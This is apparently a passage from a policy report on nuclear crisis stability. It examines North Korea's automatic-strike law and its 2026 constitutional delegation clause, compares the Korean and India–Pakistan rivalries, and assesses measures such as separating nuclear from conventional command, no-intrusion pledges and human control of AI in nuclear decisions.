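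North Korea's law has an unusually direct link to South Korea's plans. Its language on imminent attacks is "undoubtedly" a reference to Kill Chain, according to the 38 North analysis. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that South Korea and the United States had also simulated killing the North's leaders in joint exercises. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, had announced that it might attack the North's missiles and leaders, and the North wrote a rule for nuclear use in reply. Kim had other aims too, including making his country's nuclear status look permanent.

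"Automatic" probably does not mean that a computer would launch the missiles. The 38 North analysis predicts that Kim would give commanders a prepared order, assigning available weapons to fixed targets, if he feared that an attack might remove him. Under the law, a command organisation whose members Kim appoints assists him throughout, so people would remain involved. The law's published text does not mention sensors like those of the Soviet Perimeter system.

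A prepared order protects Kim's personal control but makes the system depend on him. If he hesitated, or died before issuing the order, his forces might do nothing. An enemy that expected this would have more reason to kill him, which would give Kim more reason to fire early. He could reduce the danger by naming a successor or giving generals more authority, but either might threaten his rule, and he has replaced senior commanders unusually often.

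A fixed plan is also badly suited to limited nuclear use. National Defense University's *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* describes a strategy North Korea was developing to strike regional targets first and deter full retaliation by threatening American cities. Han reports that North Korean forces now simulate nuclear strikes on air bases, ports and command posts in the South. A prepared order to fire all available weapons would give Kim no way to stop after a few such strikes.

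The automatic clause does not define "danger", which could cover a cyberattack or jamming as well as a bomb. AI-assisted intrusions could therefore make the clause more dangerous even if nobody meant them to disable nuclear command. One team in the *Hacking Nuclear Stability* wargame created a similar risk with its retaliation order.

The two Koreas' rules could also trigger each other. If North Korea moved its launchers out of their bases to protect them, South Korea could take this as a sign of an impending attack and activate Kill Chain. Kim would then face the imminent threat to his command that his law describes.

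### The 2026 constitution

North Korea amended its constitution on 23 March 2026. Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* that South Korea released a version in May and North Korea posted the full text in November. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate to the nuclear command organisation the authority to use them.

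Some press coverage, including Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, attributed the automatic-strike clause to the constitutional revision, but that clause comes from the 2022 law. Article 89 only permits Kim to delegate.

Analysts disagree about whether this changes anything. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls the constitutional article North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. It describes the article as probably a response to South Korea's strike plans and to the risk that scattered mobile launchers could lose contact with the capital. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the article merely publicises wartime plans that have probably existed for years, and that the 2022 law already provided for delegation.

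However, the earlier 38 North analysis found nothing in that law that delegated launch authority. The published wording supports this reading, since the command organisation's only role under the law is to assist Kim. The written option to delegate is therefore new, though Kim may have arranged it privately long before.

The timing of the North Korean amendments suggests another motive. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader the following month. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, considers the amendments a likely response to these events. If so, AI may have contributed indirectly, through its role in the Iran campaign. But Bulin cites no North Korean official who gave this reason, and Kim's fear of decapitation was already clear in 2022. The *Quick Take*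 also describes the constitution as probably combining changes made at several sessions since 2021.

*S. Korea conducts 1st test launch of hypersonic glide vehicle* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that South Korea tested its first hypersonic glide vehicle on 8 October 2026 and that its president inspected the Hyunmoo-5, a large missile for destroying bunkers. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, cites a South Korean spokesman who called a North Korean missile test a protest against that launch, but dates the North Korean test to 3 October, five days before the launch. Either the date or the explanation must be wrong. At a party congress in February, Kim Jong Un also ordered work on AI and space technology for defence.

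### Comparing the two rivalries

The table uses the end of 2022 as a rough start for modern AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, less than three months after North Korea passed its law.

| Predicted response | India and Pakistan | The two Koreas | Under way by the end of 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The stronger side prepares to strike first** | Debated in India, which officially rejects nuclear first use | South Korea's Kill Chain, with conventional missiles | Yes |
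| **A threat to command becomes grounds for nuclear use** | No published rule | North Korea's law | Yes |
| **The weaker side plans early, limited use** | Pakistan's short-range weapons | North Korea's short-range weapons | Yes |
| **Forces become ready to launch faster** | India's canister missiles | North Korea's law requires constant readiness | Yes |
| **Leaders delegate launch authority** | No announced change | Constitution allows it | No, at least in public |

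Most of the responses the theory predicts appeared, but nearly all of them began before AI could have caused them. Accurate missiles, short distances and conventional inferiority were enough to produce them. AI could still make these responses more dangerous, for example by helping South Korea find North Korean launchers quickly enough for Kill Chain to work.

Pakistan published no rule for nuclear use after a missile landed close to its nuclear headquarters, while North Korea wrote one although nobody had attacked its command. One possible reason for the difference is that South Korea openly plans to target North Korea's leaders, whereas India has announced no such plan against Pakistan's. North Korea also depends on one man to order a launch, while Pakistan has a council and a powerful army that could outlast any single leader. Pakistan may also have changed its secret orders after May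 2025, and outsiders would probably not learn of the change until the next crisis.

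## Measures that reduce the pressure to strike early

Governments can reduce the pressure to strike early by making their command systems less exposed, easing fears about each other's intentions and planning to fire less quickly. They cannot change the short distances that let neighbours' missiles reach Pakistan and North Korea within minutes. Many of the most detailed proposals come from the Carnegie Endowment and date from 2018 to 2021, before AI models could break into defended networks. They remain useful because they address the fear of losing command, which predates AI.

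### Separating nuclear from conventional systems

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that conventional attacks on shared sensors and communication links could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted, and describes three ways this could happen.

Crisis instability arises when an attacked state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, give the example of Russian early-warning radars, which also track objects in space. The United States might bomb one to protect its satellites, and Moscow could take the bombing as the start of a disarming strike.

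The second, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning", can affect even a state that is confident it can retaliate. For example, China might destroy American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past regional missile defences. Washington could conclude that China was clearing the way for nuclear missiles.

The third, the "damage-limitation window", comes from the American policy of damage limitation. The United States would need its best sensors to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. If it were losing them, its leaders might feel they had to act before the chance disappeared. In a later preface, Acton says he does not think such an attack would work against China or Russia, but he worries that leaders may not know how badly it would fail. A state can therefore feel pressure to escalate because it is losing an advantage, even if its own deterrent is safe.

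If nuclear and conventional command systems were separate, an attack on conventional forces would no longer threaten nuclear command, and governments would have less reason to fear for it. But China may prefer the overlap, because an enemy that fears hitting nuclear forces by mistake may leave nearby conventional forces alone. For Russia, the main obstacle is cost. Complete separation is also unlikely because every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

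Separation could even make a planned attack more tempting. In Schneider's scheme, a separate network with only a few hubs is the kind most likely to lead to deliberate nuclear use. A state that separates its nuclear network therefore needs to add backup paths too. Since the Cold War, the United States has instead cut backups to save money, according to Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019).

A cheaper remedy is to plan for conventional wars in ways that depend less on attacking systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces. Acton's example is the defence of the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops and relies on rapid reinforcement. To gain time for reinforcements to arrive, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems. Stationing more troops in the region would provoke Moscow in peacetime but reduce the need for those strikes in a war.

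### When protection looks like preparation

Backup links and command posts that can recover quickly would make command systems less vulnerable and so reduce a rival's temptation to attack. Governments can build them without other countries' agreement. They can also look for faults in their own systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) describes a "fail-safe" review of nuclear weapons, command and warning systems that Congress required the Pentagon to conduct.

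The main objection to improving command systems is that a rival may see it as preparation for nuclear war. *China–US Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite et al., 2021), written by American and Chinese experts, discusses this at length. China believes that American upgrades go well beyond cybersecurity and would help the United States carry out a pre-emptive nuclear attack. That fear has some basis, since a president who expects to keep control throughout a nuclear war has one less reason to avoid starting it.

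Some improvements to command systems are more threatening than others. Retaliation requires little more than getting a short order to the surviving weapons, as Desmond Ball pointed out in 1981. Hunting mobile launchers requires live tracking, rapid retargeting and constant contact with the attacking forces. A buried cable or a spare generator therefore helps a state retaliate much more than it helps it hunt launchers. One Chinese participant accordingly favoured isolated networks, secure supply chains and backups, but objected to resilience meant to offset the other side's nuclear forces.

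This distinction helps less with satellites and software, because they can serve both purposes and a rival cannot inspect them. The United States also designs its nuclear forces mainly with Russia in mind, so it is unlikely to give up a useful upgrade to reassure China.

Better command systems narrow the gap between the two states, and leave less to gain from a disarming strike, only if the more exposed state makes the improvements; if the better-protected state does, the gap widens. The stronger state therefore has reason to tolerate its rival's backups, and the participants suggested that both governments could recognise some Chinese measures as stabilising. Some protective measures also carry risks. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi warn that China's new early-warning system, which could help its missiles escape an attack, might misidentify an American missile test as an attack.

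### A pledge to stay out of nuclear networks

States could promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. For cyberattacks, such a promise is almost impossible to check, because spying and sabotage begin with the same kind of break-in. Acton explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that working out what a piece of malware does can take longer than a crisis allows. Even if the malware can only collect information, an attacker might be able to use the same security flaw to install malware that does damage.

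A ban on all intrusion into nuclear command systems, including spying, avoids the need to judge intent. The target only has to find an intruder and work out who sent it. Inspectors could not confirm that a state was complying, but Acton thinks the ban might still be enforceable, because a state tempted to cheat would have to consider that the target might discover the intrusion and respond in kind.

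The pledge works better when the target can retaliate more strongly. Suppose an intrusion is worth 10 points to the intruder, and retaliation would do it 40 points of harm. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. If a less skilled target could do only 15 points of harm, cheating is worthwhile at any chance below 67 per cent. If the target could do only 8, cheating is worthwhile even if discovery is certain. The pledge is therefore weakest between unequal states, where fear of a disarming strike is likely to be greatest.

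The discussions described by Levite and colleagues fit this pattern. Chinese experts generally welcomed the idea and doubted that China could attack American nuclear command as effectively as the United States could attack China's. American experts found it inadvisable or impractical. They feared it would weaken deterrence and doubted that China would keep its word.

A ban on spying inside command networks can also reduce stability. A government might learn from this access that its rival is not preparing to attack, and could become more nervous without it. It would still have satellites and intercepted signals, which do not put foreign code inside the rival's command system.

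The two sides would also have to decide which systems the pledge covers. They could agree on a general description, such as command posts and warning radars, or exchange lists. Or each could complain when it found an intruder in a vital system and expect the other to withdraw. A list would reveal which systems matter most, and a complaint would show the intruder that it had been detected. Governments might accept either disclosure in peacetime but would hesitate to make it in a crisis.

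Identifying the intruder is harder still. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that hackers had entered its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Cheap AI hacking tools will probably increase the number of possible culprits, though they may also help defenders find intruders.

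Acton's precedent is a 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Three years later, an American counterintelligence agency assessed that Chinese cyber activity was lower than before the agreement. This shows that an unverifiable promise can change behaviour, at least for a while. But early warning of a nuclear attack is worth far more to a government than a company's designs, so the temptation to cheat would be greater.

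Governments could more easily promise that only a head of state or government may approve a cyber operation against another country's nuclear command. Acton would also require planners to offer at least one option that leaves those systems alone. A rival could not verify this promise either, and it would not stop a leader determined to approve such an operation. But it could stop an intelligence agency from taking a risk without the leader's knowledge, and a government could adopt the rule in secret without waiting for anyone else.

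### Reducing fear in a crisis

Several other proposals are meant to keep governments from assuming the worst. Acton, Li and Zhao suggest exchanging information and limiting anti-satellite weapons. Su and colleagues propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", under which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning.

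| Proposal | How it might reduce fear | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data exchanges** | Fewer worst-case guesses about forces | Weaker states rely on secrecy to protect their weapons | Share plans and numbers but not locations |
| **Crisis lines** | A government can quickly explain a malfunction or deny an intrusion | The other side may not believe it | Even a doubtful explanation may buy time to investigate |
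| **Autonomous incidents agreement** | An accident looks less like an attack | Outsiders cannot see how autonomous a machine is | Advance notice helps even without proof |
| **Ban on testing dedicated anti-satellite weapons** | Warning satellites in high orbits are safer | Missile interceptors can also hit satellites | Dedicated weapons may threaten the highest satellites more |

Data exchanges work best for capabilities that a state can reveal and still use. For example, Acton, Li and Zhao suggest that Russia and the United States notify each other before gathering large numbers of cruise-missile carriers within range of the other's strategic targets. Data exchanges would not cover secret access to a rival's command network, because revealing it would let the rival close it off. They would therefore leave Gartzke and Lindsay's cyber commitment problem unsolved.

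Horowitz models his proposal on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union used notifications and shared information to prevent misunderstandings between their navies. He thinks that agreement only slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. His version would work best in peacetime. It addresses the problem that a government whose drone rams a foreign ship cannot easily prove the software was at fault.

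The agreement might be most useful under water. Acton, Li and Zhao point out that a state may be unable to tell whether an enemy is hunting its attack submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles. They expect navies to take more risks with uncrewed vehicles because no crew would die. Advance notice could make a chance encounter less alarming, but it would not reassure a state that its rival could no longer track its submarines.

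Another objection to all these measures is that openness about military AI could reveal a country's capabilities or help a rival make its own systems more reliable, as Horowitz notes. The United States may be especially reluctant to take that risk with China.

### Doctrine that leaves more time

Governments can also avoid responding to fear of an attack with standing orders to fire quickly. If a state plans to ride out an attack, losing a warning radar is less urgent because its retaliation does not depend on launching before the missiles land. Acton argues that reducing or abandoning plans to launch under attack would therefore make conventional strikes on shared warning systems less dangerous.

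Supporters of launch on warning reply that it protects silos and makes a disarming strike less attractive. The United States can do without it because it has submarines at sea, as the Biden administration came close to admitting in 2022. China has less reason to trust its submarines, and North Korea would give up one of its few ways to use its weapons before losing them. As with the pledge against intrusion, the states whose fear is most dangerous would find restraint hardest. The United States and Russia could still be the first to give up launch on warning, but Su and colleagues find that states with such postures seem to be holding to them more firmly.

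As a compromise, a state could keep the option of launching quickly but not maintain that posture every day. Acton expects that if China adopts launch under attack, it will more probably do so temporarily in a crisis than routinely. That would reduce the danger of a peacetime false alarm but concentrate the risk in crises, when each side is most likely to misread the other.

Slower decisions can help even when the information is good. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026, one panellist argued that delay gives diplomats and other human channels time to calm a crisis. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, which treats adoption as a race. A government could promise to use any time AI saves for deliberation, but rivals could check that promise only through its procedures and exercises,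 and they see little of either.

A no-first-use promise directly rules out a pre-emptive nuclear strike. In October 2026, India told a UN committee that it was ready to turn its promise into a multilateral legal arrangement, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Sceptics say a government can break the promise in minutes. The promise would be more convincing if the state also kept its warheads apart from its missiles, because a surprise attack would then take longer to prepare.

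A no-first-use promise also does little to address conventional and cyber threats. Chinese and Russian leaders worry that the United States could attack their nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, and an American promise would leave it free to do so. Pakistan, which relies on early nuclear use to stop a stronger army, would give up far more than India by making the promise. The promise would reassure weaker states more if the stronger state also agreed not to attack their nuclear command by non-nuclear means.

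### What human control leaves out

Governments have made more progress on keeping AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States said humans should control the actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on something narrower in November 2024, affirming human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 REAIM summit on responsible military AI also calls for human control in nuclear decisions.

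A fully automated version of the Soviet Perimeter system would conflict with these commitments, and a broad reading of "informing" might require people to check an AI system's warning of an attack. But Su and colleagues note that governments have not fully specified which actions must remain under human control. Horowitz adds that the states most afraid of losing their leaders may refuse even a narrow agreement, because they value an automatic trigger most.

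The larger problem is that almost every step toward early nuclear use can happen with people in charge. An intelligence agency can use AI to find a rival's launchers, and hackers can use it to enter the rival's command network. The frightened rival can then adopt launch on warning or give its generals authority to fire. If its president orders a pre-emptive strike after a long discussion with human advisers, the order is consistent with the Biden–Xi agreement, which only calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

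Officials from some non-nuclear states have also objected, fearing that emphasising human control would make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Because of such doubts, the United States left the principle of human control out of a 2023 declaration on military AI for which it was seeking wide support.

A requirement for human control could do more to reduce the pressure to strike early if governments defined control as having the time and information to reject a machine's advice, rather than as a person's presence at the end of the process. A president with two minutes and one computer-generated warning meets the literal requirement but has little real control. A rule that required independent human assessment of the raw sensor data, and enough time to consider it, would restrict launch on warning as well as AI, which is probably why it would be much harder to negotiate.

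### Talks in late 2026

Recent diplomacy has mostly repeated the human-control principle. Xi visited the White House in September 2026 and called for regular contact between the US and Chinese armed forces to prevent crises. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and the two governments reached no agreement on AI.

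They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported Xi saying more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Bessent's wording covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement, but it is vaguer and rests on one official's television interview. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a promise to stay out of nuclear command networks.

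The nuclear states have been willing to accept little in wider forums. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Britain and France among the nine opponents, although all three had endorsed human control in 2022. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against the resolution. It covered whole command systems rather than only decisions on nuclear use, which may explain some of the opposition.

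The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired earlier that year. ETV Bharat reported on 5 December that 75 countries at a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons had called for full human control of nuclear weapons and warned about AI in command systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.
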